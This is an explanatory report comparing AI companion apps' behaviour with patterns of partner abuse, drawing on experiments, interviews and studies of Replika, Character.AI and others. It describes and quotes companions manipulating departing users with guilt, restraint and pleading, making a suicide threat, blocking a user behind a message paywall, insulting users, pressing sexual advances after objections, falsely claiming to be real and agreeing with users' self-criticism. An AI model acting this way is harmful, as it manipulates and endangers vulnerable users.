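The result for guilt may not apply to long relationships. Participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and the researchers expected guilt to require more closeness. The mediation analysis is also weaker evidence than the main comparison. The researchers randomly assigned the replies, so the replies must have caused the difference in how long people stayed. But they didn't assign the feelings, and staying longer may have led people to report more curiosity afterwards.

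The researchers then read 250 conversations that had continued, fifty for each manipulative reply. In about three-quarters, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough," and another, after the message about grabbing an arm, offered to talk again after eight that evening. People seem to have used the same manners they would with a person, and each polite answer let the companion reply again.

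Others reacted negatively, making up 32.6% of those who kept writing after the restraint message and 20.8% after the pleading message. One person recognized the appeal to guilt and joked about it, telling Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

Another experiment, with 1,160 adults, compared the hint with a neutral goodbye after five or fifteen minutes of conversation. The hint worked equally well after both, and again raised curiosity but not enjoyment. So this tactic doesn't need a relationship to work. That makes it even less like pressure between partners, which usually draws on affection or fear that has built up over time.

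This evidence doesn't show how such replies affect someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. The participants were paid adults who said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and some may have thought that continuing the chat was part of the task. An extra minute does little harm by itself. The researchers suggest that later work study teenagers and the effects of repeated exposure.

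### The cost to the company

In the experiment on quitting, participants imagined using an app from a fictional company, Companiona. After reading a single exchange, they rated how likely they were to leave the app and to complain about it to others, how liable the company should be, and whether it deserved to be sued.

People rated the restraint and pleading messages worse than a neutral reply on all four measures. The average rating for deserving to be sued was 17 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 31 after the pleading and 37 after the restraint, all well below the middle of the scale. Insistent questions made people more likely to want to quit and to complain. The hint had no reliable effect on any of the four ratings, even though it had kept people talking longest in the earlier experiment.

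The replies that look most like an abusive partner's are thus the most likely to drive customers away. If a company removed every reply that annoyed its users, its companion would no longer grab a user's arm or beg, but it could still drop hints. It would then look less abusive and might keep users for longer.

In Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when it takes the form of a hint. His own data support a slightly weaker claim. When asked directly, people did rate the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they didn't hold it against the company. Recognising the tactic may still help. According to a summary of the research in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), when people perceive an intent to manipulate them, curiosity is less likely to keep them in the conversation.

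### Leaving for good

The experiments tested only logging off for the night, which is different from ending a relationship. The evidence on ending a relationship comes from a few personal accounts. Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account or leaving it unused. Some companions reportedly made this worse by describing themselves as hurt or afraid. Guilt may therefore matter a great deal after months with a companion, even though it had no measurable effect after fifteen minutes with Jessie.

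Two participants in Chen and Hiniker's interview study had trouble leaving their companions, although neither reported a threat. A 21-year-old woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed the support. She said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything", and she wondered whether to keep the app. When she logged in again years later to look up her chats for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. A 20-year-old man wanted to leave Kindroid but went back because the companions' moving faces and waving hands seemed lifelike.

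When a young woman wanted to break up with the Character.AI companion that had told her to change her dress before a party, it answered, "Please don't leave me... If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself."

In this message, the companion threatens a specific act depending on what she does, unlike the pleading in the farewell study. The threat fits the fuller version of the threatening pattern better than the one limited to physical harm, because the companion threatened only itself and has no body to harm. She reported only one threat, so O'Leary's rule would not count it as abuse on its own, but it followed repeated insults and possessive remarks.

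A user had created the persona from a fictional character with a mental illness, and a language model playing such a character may produce a suicide threat because it suits the story. The case is therefore poor evidence that anyone at the company wanted companions to behave this way, but it does show that nothing in the product stopped the message from reaching her. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies need safeguards against such threats and that companions should accept the end of a relationship gracefully.

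Tamagotchis, the electronic pets of the 1990s, could die if their owners neglected them, and some children were distressed when their pets died. Knox and colleagues point out that some well-kept Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a mate and left. They suggest that an AI companion's story could also end happily, so that a user could stop without feeling that they had abandoned it.

### A human partner's suicide threat

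People who leave abusive partners often hear suicide threats too. Suicide threats were one of the seven themes that Kurbatfinski and colleagues found in their interviews, mostly among participants from sexual and gender minorities. *He Will Not Leave Us Alone*, a study of people's written requests to American courts for protection from a partner, found that defendants often threatened suicide when the plaintiff tried to end the relationship. After the farewell experiment, one participant wrote on Reddit that Jessie's reply reminded him of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if he left.

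A human partner may carry out a threat of suicide. In the court statements, one defendant attempted suicide because the plaintiff would not take him back. The person leaving has to choose between staying and risking a death for which they may blame themselves for years. The partner may also be in real despair, so it isn't safe to dismiss the threat as a tactic.

The partner may be dangerous to others as well. After another plaintiff tried to end her marriage, her husband made her drive while he held a gun and threatened to kill himself. *Detecting Patterns of Intimate Partner Violence*, which analysed posts by victims, includes a similar case in which a man asked his partner whether they still wanted to be with him. When the partner said no, he said twice that they were going to make him commit suicide. He started to drive when the partner wanted to get out of the car. In cases like these,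 the other person also learns from the suicide threat that someone nearby is armed or driving and no longer cares whether he survives.

The woman on Character.AI faced none of this, because her companion could not physically harm her or die if she closed the app. She knew that, but she told the researchers that the suicide threat "scared me a lot because, although it's not a real person," suicide is not a light subject, and she called it triggering.

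Her fear didn't depend on believing that the companion would die. She had spent months in a romantic relationship with it, and a message about suicide can bring back someone's worst memories whether a person or a chatbot sends it. Michal Luria, who studies people's relationships with computers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says in Karpas's report that nearly all users realise they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing it doesn't change how their brains respond.

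The relationship ended despite the threat, and she has since been afraid to try another with an AI.

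## Do companions withhold affection or support?

Companions rarely withhold affection, because most companies sell them as always available. The clearest exception is an AI boyfriend that blocked a user when they argued. Most documented losses of affection or support come from a company's decision, such as a message limit, a new filter or a shutdown. These losses can cause grief.

### Withholding between partners

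Between partners, withholding often works as a punishment. It starts after the other person has done something unwelcome and ends when they give in. For example, a woman tells her husband that she will spend Christmas with her parents, and he hardly speaks to her for a week. When she cancels the trip, he is affectionate again the same evening. He never asked her to cancel it, but she has learned to expect the same treatment if she plans another trip.

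The Government of Canada discussion paper divides abusive tactics into neglectful and deliberate ones. Neglectful tactics include ignoring someone's attempts to interact, speaking to them only when necessary and refusing to validate their feelings. Deliberate tactics, such as insults, intimidation and jealous checking, are more aggressive forms of control. Neglectful tactics can be hard to detect because the person using them may have come to see them as normal. But the paper also calls both kinds wilful, which is hard to reconcile with the person not realising that they are doing anything wrong.

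A husband's silence can look like neglect even if he planned it. It works as a means of control because his warmth returns when his wife complies. A companion that merely gives a dull or unsympathetic answer is therefore a weak match for the pattern.

### The promise of constant availability

Taylor (2022) reported in *I downloaded an infamously creepy A.I. bot app* that Replika's makers advertise a companion who is "always here to listen". In its App Store listing for *BIMOBIMO*, Palette Beat promises that users are "never alone". A companion that withdrew for days would break these promises. Constant availability is the opposite of withholding, though it may still encourage dependence.

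In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, companions demanded affection more often than they refused it. The Maoxiang user told her companion every morning that she loved him. He then repeatedly asked whether she really did and never accepted her answer.

A 24-year-old man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he ended up asking what was worrying it. This slightly resembles the neglectful tactic of not validating someone's feelings, but he had asked how the companion was, and it was seeking more contact with him.

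Some users ask for coldness. Hill (2025) describes a video in which a woman asked ChatGPT to play a neglectful boyfriend, and it cheerfully agreed. A chatbot playing this role is still giving the user the attention they asked for.

### The companion that blocked its user

The 23-year-old BIMOBIMO user whose companion had sympathised with her about a concert also said that he would angrily block her when they argued, and that she had to work to win him back. The app gave her a limited number of free messages a day. "But when you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she told Chen and Hiniker, and then she had to pay for more.

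This fits the withholding pattern well. The companion acted angry and cut off contact, then restored it after she had worked for it. She said this happened whenever they argued, so it may also meet O'Leary's requirement that the behavior recur. Unlike in most quarrels between partners, a third party earned money, through the paywall, when she tried to make up.

It is less clear that anyone designed the quarrels for that purpose. The company must have set the message limit, since a language model does not decide how many free messages an account receives. But the quarrels, like other companions' jealousy, may have come from fiction in the model's training data, or from another user, since BIMOBIMO lets users create characters.

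Someone at the company programmed the block if the app really locked the chat, but the model may have improvised it if the companion only wrote that it had blocked her. In her account, the arguments used up her allowance, which suggests that she could still send messages.

A long, happy conversation would also use up the allowance. Researchers could find out whether the quarrels were a sales technique from internal company records, or by testing whether companions start more arguments when users are close to their limit. One user's account can show only that the company stood to profit from a quarrel.

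Chatbots made by Friend, a companion start-up, could block users, and the company's founder defended this. Friend's website introduced visitors to chatbots that said they were going through a personal crisis. *Friend's AI chatbots have issues — and they want your help* (Robison, 2024) reports that one chatbot, which said it had been mugged, swore at a journalist and blocked him after he taunted it. The founder, Avi Schiffmann, confirmed that this had happened to others and said that blocking "makes you respect the AI more".

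Blocking was therefore an accepted part of Friend's design, but Schiffmann had only considered charging for messages, so users who tried to make up did not face a paywall. People who block someone for mocking them are also usually setting a boundary, not trying to control that person. The BIMOBIMO case does have such a paywall but, unlike the Friend case, no stated intention.

### When the company withdraws something

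A persona goes cold towards one user in response to something in their conversation, whereas a company changes its product for thousands of users at once, usually without regard to what any of them has said. A persona can even show affection while the company is preparing to withdraw the model behind it. On the eve of GPT-4o's retirement, a user of the Chinese app RedNote said that the chatbot had "proposed" to her, according to The Standard's *Shifting social dynamics*.

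*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 company decisions that disrupted existing relationships with companions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. The table shows what changed and how many of the decisions the paper attributes to safety or regulation, based on company statements and news reports.

| What the company did | Example | Decisions | Attributed to safety or regulation |
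|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrew a service, character or model | Soulmate's shutdown | 11 | 5 |
| Limited the amount or storage of conversation | Chai showing only the last 14 days of chat | 7 | 2 |
| Narrowed what users and companions could discuss or act out | Character.AI's restrictions on romance for teenagers | 5 | 5 |
| Changed the underlying model | Character.AI's switch to PipSqueak 2 | 4 | 1 |
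| Removed a way of reaching the companion | SpicyChat's removal from Apple's App Store | 2 | 1 |
| Removed a feature | Replika's removal of erotic role-play | 1 | 1 |

Half of the decisions fall under safety or regulation, a broad category that includes both measures to protect children and the copyright claims that led Character.AI to remove some characters. Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access altogether or if it provoked a documented negative reaction, so their list can't show how often updates upset users.

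**Message limits.** 404 Media's *'Lobotomized'* reports that Character.AI tightened its limits for free users in 2026, and attributes this and other changes to high running costs and new regulation. The company opened a feedback thread that drew about 1,000 comments, nearly all negative. But the thread was about a new model, and users were also angry about advertisements and filters, so it is poor evidence of distress over the limits. Chai's users discovered some of its limits only when the companion stopped mid-conversation, and the explanation came later.

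Some apps also charge for closeness. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues tested five popular companion apps in November 2025, following a script before and after paying for a subscription. On Linky, Paradot and Replika, users had to reach higher relationship levels to unlock features such as greater "intimacy". A researcher using Paradot was told that the companion was forming memories, then was offered an upgrade when trying to view them. This holds something back, but it doesn't take away affection the user already had.

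In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play without announcing it first. Users could still talk to their companions, but the companions now rejected advances they had previously welcomed. Do and colleagues attribute the decision to regulatory and legal pressure. They also summarise a study by De Freitas and others, which found that the change could make users feel that their companion had become someone else, leading to mourning and worse mental health. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) recounts other research which found that users felt betrayed and compared the change to a death. From the user's side, this is the company decision that looks most like withholding, because the companion is still there but rejects them.

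The companion app **Soulmate** closed later in 2023, after what Do and colleagues describe as organisational changes. Users had about a week's notice and no help in moving their companions elsewhere. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines, collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the closure. Many described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. Users who thought of the companion as an idea that could be moved tried to recreate it on another service. Others thought it existed only on Soulmate and grieved for it as lost.

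**GPT-4o.** In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, presenting the change as technical progress. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o, posted on X over nine days. In about 27% of them, users expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and in 13% they described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." The posts came from only 381 accounts, all taking part in a protest, so they are weak evidence of how ordinary users felt.

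Users who complained about losing their choice of model were almost twice as likely as others to write about their rights, but not reliably more likely to write about grief or betrayal. Many also blamed someone for the loss. One wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "This feels cruel, Sam." OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days, then retired it in February 2026. In *Saving My AI Boyfriend*, O'Farrell describes a "mass AI breakup" after that change, with a new model whose replies no longer included "I love you" and resisted intimacy classed as inappropriate.

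### Distress across whole communities

Studies of a single protest or shutdown tend to draw on the people who were most upset. For a broader picture, Do and colleagues analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from communities devoted to particular platforms. The posts and comments covered 19 of the 30 decisions, from 90 days before each one to 14 days after. The researchers used software to detect language associated with anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and measured the emotional tone of words associated with grief.

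They then estimated how far each measure departed from its earlier trend. They also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for events that might have upset everyone that week. Immediately after a decision took effect, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased, and grief-related language became more emotionally intense. Expressions of suicidal thoughts, loneliness, stress and depression increased more when the company had removed or severely restricted something that sustained the relationship.

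This is the best evidence that the distress goes beyond a few striking posts, but it describes forums rather than individual people. Distressed users may have posted more than usual while everyone else stayed quiet. The software may also have misclassified exaggerated complaints as suicidal thoughts.

### Does a company's withdrawal count as withholding?

Someone who judges abuse by the harm it does has reason to say that companions withhold affection or support. The Government of Canada paper calls this an effects-based approach and says health and counselling services typically use it. O'Leary's rule also doesn't depend on motive, but it requires the behaviour to recur, and a shutdown happens once.

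Users may also respond to a changed companion much as people do to a silent partner. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts about endings in five Reddit communities. Users who believed a change could be reversed became trapped in repeated attempts to fix the companion. Those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure.

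Users can also find it hard to tell a company's decision from a persona's mood. 404 Media's *'No Bot is Themselves Anymore'* reported that Character.AI users noticed their companions answering curtly while the company denied making "major changes". A user could easily think they had said something wrong. ChatGPT began passing some conversations about emotional distress to different models as a safety measure. Some users complained that this interrupted them, and the change of manner would have come just when they were looking for comfort.

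But when a company shuts down a service or retires a model, users can't restore it by apologising or giving in. The company isn't punishing them for what they said, and it usually loses their attention as a result. A partner who withholds affection or support wants the other person to stay and behave differently. When users protested the retirement of GPT-4o in August 2025, the company gave in.

Withdrawing a companion may also be the responsible choice. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in late 2025, after a boy's suicide led to legal and regulatory pressure. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed, although several users described it as "absolute hell". Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* describes two entrepreneurs who closed their own chatbot. If every painful withdrawal counted as abuse, a company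 with an unsafe companion would have to keep it running to avoid the charge.

A company can still be at fault for how it withdraws something. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than people who weren't, especially if they were strongly attached. Companies failed to give adequate notice in 20 of the 30 decisions, and in 22 they offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations. That is careless treatment of people the companies had encouraged to become attached, but it isn't a way of making them comply.

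Paid message limits are harder to classify because the user can get the companion back by paying. A limit that the company states in advance is an ordinary price, like a therapist's hourly fee. A limit is closer to withholding when the companion starts a quarrel and turns the user away, and the user then has to pay for the messages they need to make up. Of the cases here, only the one on BIMOBIMO comes close to this.

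## Do companions belittle users or flatter them?

Companions sometimes insult users, but users describe affection from companions far more often. Affection also seems to do more to make users rely on a companion. Of the four patterns, denigration covers the insults, but none covers praise, declarations of love or appeals for care. One longer classification of partner abuse includes affection, though mainly when it follows other abuse.

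### Insults in Replika conversations

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed 35,390 excerpts from conversations with Replika. About 10,000 users had posted them on the app's largest Reddit forum between March 2017 and March 2023. Most were posted as screenshots, so the researchers could read the companion's own words as well as the users' comments on them.

The researchers began with categories from earlier research on harm from AI systems, but these left out manipulation, sexual harassment and infidelity. They added ideas from research on human relationships and settled on thirteen harmful behaviours in six categories. Two researchers sorted 2,000 excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. GPT-4o may have been more likely to label an excerpt harmful, since the two researchers found harm in about 23% of their excerpts, while 29% of the whole collection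 was labelled harmful.

The table below gives each category's share of the harmful behaviour, not of all the excerpts, along with the closest of the four patterns.

| Category | Behaviours included | Share | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial behaviour (10%), physical aggression (8%) | 34.3% | Threatening, but only where Replika menaced the user |
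| Relational transgression | Disregard (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) | 25.9% | Restriction for control; withholding, loosely, for disregard |
| False or misleading information | False claims about the world or about Replika itself | 18.7% | None |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Verbal abuse (6.4%), biased opinion (3%) | 9.4% | Denigration |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | Substance abuse (4.5%), self-harm and suicide (2.9%) | 7.4% | None |
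| Privacy violations | Seeming to watch users or to know things they had not said | 4.1% | Restriction, if it amounts to surveillance |

The study's "verbal abuse" category closely matches denigration. Replika told users that they were worthless, were failures and couldn't even get a girlfriend. The category contains 658 cases, just under 2% of all the excerpts, and also includes abuse of other people.

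Even 2% is not a rate for ordinary use, because users chose what to post, and an insult from an app sold as a friend is more worth posting than a pleasant chat. The excerpts are also short, so they can't show whether Replika insulted the same person week after week, as O'Leary's rule requires.

Harassment and violence is the largest category, but much of it was not aimed at the user. It includes stories in which Replika robbed a bank or attacked fictional characters. Some users also gave the companion virtual weapons to see what it would do.

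Sexual misconduct is more serious. Some users, including minors, reported advances that continued after they objected. Chen and Hiniker found similar behaviour in newer products. The Maoxiang user told them that her companion made every topic sexual. When she complained, it said that their relationship had reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature.

The four patterns don't cover sexual aggression. This may be partly deliberate, because *Preliminary Taxonomy of Psychological Abuse Strategies* (Rodríguez-Carballeira, Escartín and colleagues, 2013) points out that most researchers treat sexual aggression as separate from physical and psychological abuse. But anyone who checked a companion against the four patterns alone would miss one of the most common complaints about Replika.

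### When agreement does the belittling

Zhang and colleagues also describe four roles that Replika played, depending on who started the harmful behaviour and how directly Replika took part. It was a perpetrator when it started the behaviour and carried it out, as with an unprovoked insult. It was an instigator when it brought up something harmful, such as taking drugs, and encouraged it or made it seem normal. When the user started the harmful behaviour, Replika was a facilitator if it helped or joined in, and an enabler if it merely approved or failed to object.

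A companion that insults a user is a perpetrator, but it can also damage the user's self-esteem as an enabler, by agreeing with their self-criticism. Replika sometimes agreed when users ran themselves down, for example by calling themselves a hot mess. In the worst cases, it responded enthusiastically to suicidal remarks.

Zhang and colleagues call this uncritical agreement "algorithmic conformity". A companion that agrees with everything will flatter a confident user and confirm a depressed user's low opinion of themselves. Belittling and flattery can therefore have the same cause, which would remain even if a company removed every insult from its companion.

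### The companion that called its user an idiot

In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, the clearest insults came from the Character.AI companion that told a young woman to change her dress and later threatened suicide. She said it made remarks such as "You look like an idiot" and "You're overreacting." The first mocks her and the second dismisses her judgement, so both fit denigration. She said such remarks were typical later in the relationship, so her case comes closer to meeting O'Leary's rule than a single screenshot does.

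As with the threat, the insults may simply have suited the character. They didn't keep her in the relationship, either.

She is the only participant the paper quotes on insults. It quotes at least twelve of the sixteen participants on affectionate behaviour, such as a marriage proposal and imaginary presents. Quotations are a poor guide to how many participants experienced each behaviour, but the difference is large.

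### How affection can build reliance

Several companions took the first step in making the relationship romantic or more intense. A 23-year-old woman who used Claude and Gemini was discussing a topic with her chatbot when it wrote an essay on the topic and thanked "my human partner" in it. She asked what it had written. It asked whether she would be willing, she said yes, and the romance began. A 22-year-old man set up a scene in which he and his ChatGPT companion slept in separate rooms, but the companion wrote itself into his bed.

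People usually become close in steps, each checking whether the other wants to go further. A companion that skips these steps can give someone a partner before they have considered whether they want one. After that, quitting the app means ending a relationship. The companion also risks nothing by declaring love early, whereas a person who does so may scare the other away.

In the interviews, validation has the clearest link to reliance. The 23-year-old BIMOBIMO user told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It answered that retreating protected her from getting hurt and was "actually a very smart thing to do." She came to trust it more and to ask for its judgement more often. Asking for advice more often is only a step towards handing over important judgements, which is one of the signs of dependence.

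Companions' memory made the approval feel personal. The same woman said her companion would suddenly mention a small detail from days earlier, which made her feel that it cared. When a 20-year-old autistic Kindroid user complained about his family, his companion described having had the same trouble with its own. The companion had no family, but he felt that they could relate to each other.

This sort of agreement comes partly from how companies train language models, and a companion can offer it at any hour. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, told Scientific American that being able to have one's feelings validated 24 hours a day carries "an incredible risk of dependency."

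**Claims to be real** give a companion's affection more weight. An 18-year-old woman's DeepSeek companion told her that its existence was "simply the truth," not something she needed to believe in. The BIMOBIMO user asked her companion whether it would look for her if it came into the real world. It said it would find her right away, and she concluded that it probably did love her. Users who believe a companion loves them have more reason to put it ahead of other people and to feel bad about neglecting it.

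Users don't have to believe such claims to become attached, however. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes Replika and ChatGPT users who formed deep attachments while denying that chatbots had "real" human qualities. The Maoxiang user knew that her companion had invented a business trip to the town she was visiting, including a meal at a good Hunan restaurant, but she still no longer felt lonely.

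**A promise to always be there** makes the companion easier to turn to than friends, who sleep, work and have troubles of their own. The Replika user who worried about dying alone said that the words "you have me" made her companion seem less like a tool and more like a person.

**Appeals for care** can make users feel needed, which gives them a reason to come back even on days when they need nothing themselves. The Maoxiang user suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform nudging her to chat. She still felt obliged to the companion because she thought it might need company more than she did, as it could feel alive only while they were talking.

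**Follow-up questions** are the mildest of these behaviours, and good friends ask them too. When the 24-year-old ChatGPT user left for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear that night how it had gone, which gave him something close to an appointment to talk again. A companion with a memory can also recall his answers later, so each conversation can make the next one feel more intimate.

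The interviews show how these behaviours could foster reliance, but not how often they do, and users valued much of what they received. The Kindroid user said that his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. In chats that 237 Character.AI users shared for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), about 80% of sessions involved seeking emotional or social support. Malfacini, cited by Knox and colleagues, argues that whether such support helps in the long run may depend on whether the companion adds to human company or replaces it.

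### Replika users who looked after the chatbot

Companions drew users into caring for them well before the current models. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed 582 posts from Replika's Reddit forum that mentioned mental health, written between June 2017 and April 2021. When the study came out, Replika combined scripted dialogue with a version of GPT-3, a much weaker language model than today's.

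Luka, the company behind Replika, advertised it as a friend with "no judgment, drama, or social anxiety", but many users said it told them that it was lonely, had missed them or was depressed. Some users called it clingy or toxic, and said it resembled an abusive partner.

Many users tried to look after their companion. One felt guilty about not talking to Replika enough and imagined her waiting by the phone. Another believed their own negativity had made the companion depressed, but could not delete it because it was their best friend.

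Laestadius and colleagues argue that role-taking, which means adopting a partner's point of view when considering one's own needs, separates dependence on Replika from dependence on other technology. Users may return to a needy companion because they worry it will be lonely without them, even when the conversations make them feel worse. People rarely have that worry about a social network they can't stop checking.

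They use the term emotional dependence for excessive attachment that continues even though the user finds the relationship harmful. They trace it to three things together: users needed support, Replika at least partly provided it, and Replika seemed to need them in return. If Replika had only made demands, people would have had less reason to stay.

The posts also describe benefits. Several users who had been suicidal said talking to Replika helped them a great deal, and one called it a "lifeline". Users described harmful experiences in 218 posts and good ones in 144, with some posts describing both. These numbers are weak evidence about the average user, because the search terms picked out people writing about loneliness, depression or suicide. Most of the lonely users said they had been lonely before they tried Replika.

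Later work on Replika extends the finding but does not fully confirm it. Zhang, Li and colleagues used the same forum as the earlier study, and some of the same years, so the two studies may include some of the same people. Monti and colleagues (2026), drawing partly on first-hand use of the app, argue that Replika risks dehumanising people by demanding emotional attention where nothing can be given in return. Their argument is moral and doesn't depend on how many users become dependent.

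Chen and Hiniker provide better confirmation. They interviewed a separately recruited group several years later and found the same appeals for care on Maoxiang and ChatGPT, so the behaviour isn't limited to Replika or to the language models of 2021.

### Affection in a longer list of abusive tactics

Denigration, withholding, threatening and restriction are all unpleasant to experience. Praise, a proposal or a promise to stay is usually welcome, so an observer who checked only for the four patterns would miss most of what Chen and Hiniker's participants described. An appeal for care would count if it included a threat, and praise might count if it came with attacks on the user's family, but neither would count by itself.

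Abuse researchers have long known that affection can help control someone. In 1992 Tolman included "contingent expressions of love", meaning love that depends on how the partner behaves, among the main forms of psychological abuse. SafeLives, a British domestic abuse charity, describes "dosing", in which an abuser gives small amounts of attention, affection and hope to keep a victim in the relationship.

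In their 2013 paper, the Spanish psychologists Rodríguez-Carballeira and colleagues compared the tactics of abusive partners, workplace bullies and manipulative groups such as cults. They classed the calculated use of affection, which they called "self-interested activation of positive emotions", as a form of emotional abuse. It appears in their lists for partners and groups but not in the one for workplaces.

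They suggest that this difference probably arises because a workplace bully usually wants to drive the victim out, whereas an abusive partner or a cult wants to keep and subdue someone, so only the partner and the cult have much use for affection. A company that earns money from engagement also wants to keep people, which suggests that its companion would resemble an abusive partner or a cult more than a bully.

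Rodríguez-Carballeira, Porrúa-García and colleagues (2014), in *Taxonomy and hierarchy of psychological abuse strategies in intimate partner relationships*, refined the list for partners, with men's abuse of women in mind. It has six categories:

- isolation
- control and manipulation of information
- control of personal life
- emotional abuse
- imposition of one's own thinking
- imposition of a subservient role

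The researchers defined each tactic by what the abuser does and left out its effects on the victim. They then asked 32 specialists to divide 100 points among the six categories according to how much each contributed to psychological abuse, and to do the same for the tactics within each category. Emotional abuse received the most points, about 25. Of the 100 points for tactics in that category, the self-interested use of positive emotions received about 15, fewer than contempt and humiliation (20) or threats (18) but more than disregard for the partner's feelings (13.5).

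The definition is narrower than the name suggests. It covers calculated expressions of love, or pleasant promises, that an abuser makes after abuse to win forgiveness and prevent a separation, as well as forgiveness or unusual leniency that the abuser offers for something the victim has supposedly done wrong. A man who hits his wife and brings her flowers the next day is a clear case.

Few companions fit this definition. The Character.AI companion came closest when, during a role-played dinner, its user told it to stop making sexual remarks. It apologised repeatedly and then started again. But a companion that has been loving from the first day has no earlier abuse to make up for, so the definition would not cover the early proposals, the constant validation or the invented business trip.

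Another tactic on the list, "self-interested idealization of the bond of dependence", fits companions better. It means strongly encouraging a partner to believe that the two depend on each other, that their bond is indestructible and that commitment must be total. The definition doesn't require earlier abuse. A companion that says it can feel alive only with the user, and will stay with them forever, encourages much the same belief.

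### Telling warmth from manipulation

Adding the self-interested use of positive emotions to the four patterns would make little difference to how they apply to companions, because its original definition requires the affection to follow abuse. Removing that condition would bring in far more cases, but also ordinary kindness. For example, comforting someone who has just lost a job makes that person more likely to return, whether the comfort comes from a companion or a good friend.

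The research on couples can't settle where ordinary behavior ends and abuse begins. In *Development and validation of the scale of psychological abuse*, Porrúa-García, Rodríguez-Carballeira and colleagues (2016) turned the taxonomy into a 19-item questionnaire and tested it on 101 women whom specialists had already identified as abused by their partners. The answers can show which abusive tactics occur together, but not how often loving couples do similar things.

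An affection category would also need more context than the other patterns. An observer can usually recognise an insult from a single message, but "I missed you" may be kind or manipulative. Participants in *Defining Psychological Abuse of Husbands Toward Wives* likewise disagreed about a group of controlling acts between partners, including emotional blackmail, and judged them largely by their context.

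A companion's warmth is easiest to judge when the user's interests and the company's differ, such as when the user wants to sleep, see a friend or cancel a subscription. Ordinary warmth doesn't depend on what the user chooses. A companion that becomes more loving whenever the user tries to leave, or cooler when they decline to pay, is using affection as a reward, much as Tolman described.

Researchers could measure this without knowing what anyone intended. They could run a conversation to the same point many times, then have a simulated user stay or leave, or buy something or refuse, and compare how affectionate the replies are. The farewell study came close, but it recorded only what companions said to people who were leaving.

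A companion that flatters everyone would pass that test, because its warmth never varies. Checking whether its approval means anything would take a separate test, in which two simulated users could give it opposite sides of the same quarrel. A supportive companion can comfort both, but if it tells each that they are right and the other is wrong, its approval is useless for deciding what to do. The Maoxiang companion that always sided with its user against her boyfriend might well fail this second test.

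It also matters whether the user or the companion increases the intimacy. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions match the closeness a user shows rather than always seek more. By that standard, the chatbot that thanked its "human partner" went too far, even though the woman was happy with the result. This would be a reason to look more closely at the companion, but it wouldn't prove that the companion had harmed her.

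False claims should be treated differently depending on whether the user knows they are part of a story. The restaurant on the invented business trip was comforting fiction, and the Maoxiang user took it that way. The DeepSeek companion, however, insisted that it truly existed, which was a claim about the world outside the story.

Appeals for care are most concerning when they recur. A companion that keeps saying it is lonely gives users a reason to return that is unrelated to their own needs. The posts Laestadius and colleagues analyzed show that some people will return for that reason even when it harms them.

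## Do users become dependent or isolated as a result?

Warm, relationship-seeking chatbots make people somewhat more attached to them, but researchers have not shown that AI companions make users dependent or isolated. In a trial with 2,028 British adults, four weeks of talking to such a chatbot left people sadder when conversations ended and keener on AI companionship, but did not detectably affect their loneliness or social ties. Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier, but this doesn't show that chatbots cause loneliness, because lonely people also seek out AI companions.

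The best way to test whether a companion's behaviour causes harm is to assign people to different chatbots at random, because the groups then start out alike on average.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. They assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

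The researchers measured loneliness on a scale of 1 to 4, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use on scales of 1 to 5, and time spent with real people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which also describes the trial, reports that they registered their research questions in advance and paid each participant $100.

None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The engaging voice was the closest thing in the trial to a chatbot designed to hold attention, so this result counts against the idea that a more engaging manner quickly makes people lonely or dependent. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether participants would have been less lonely without one.

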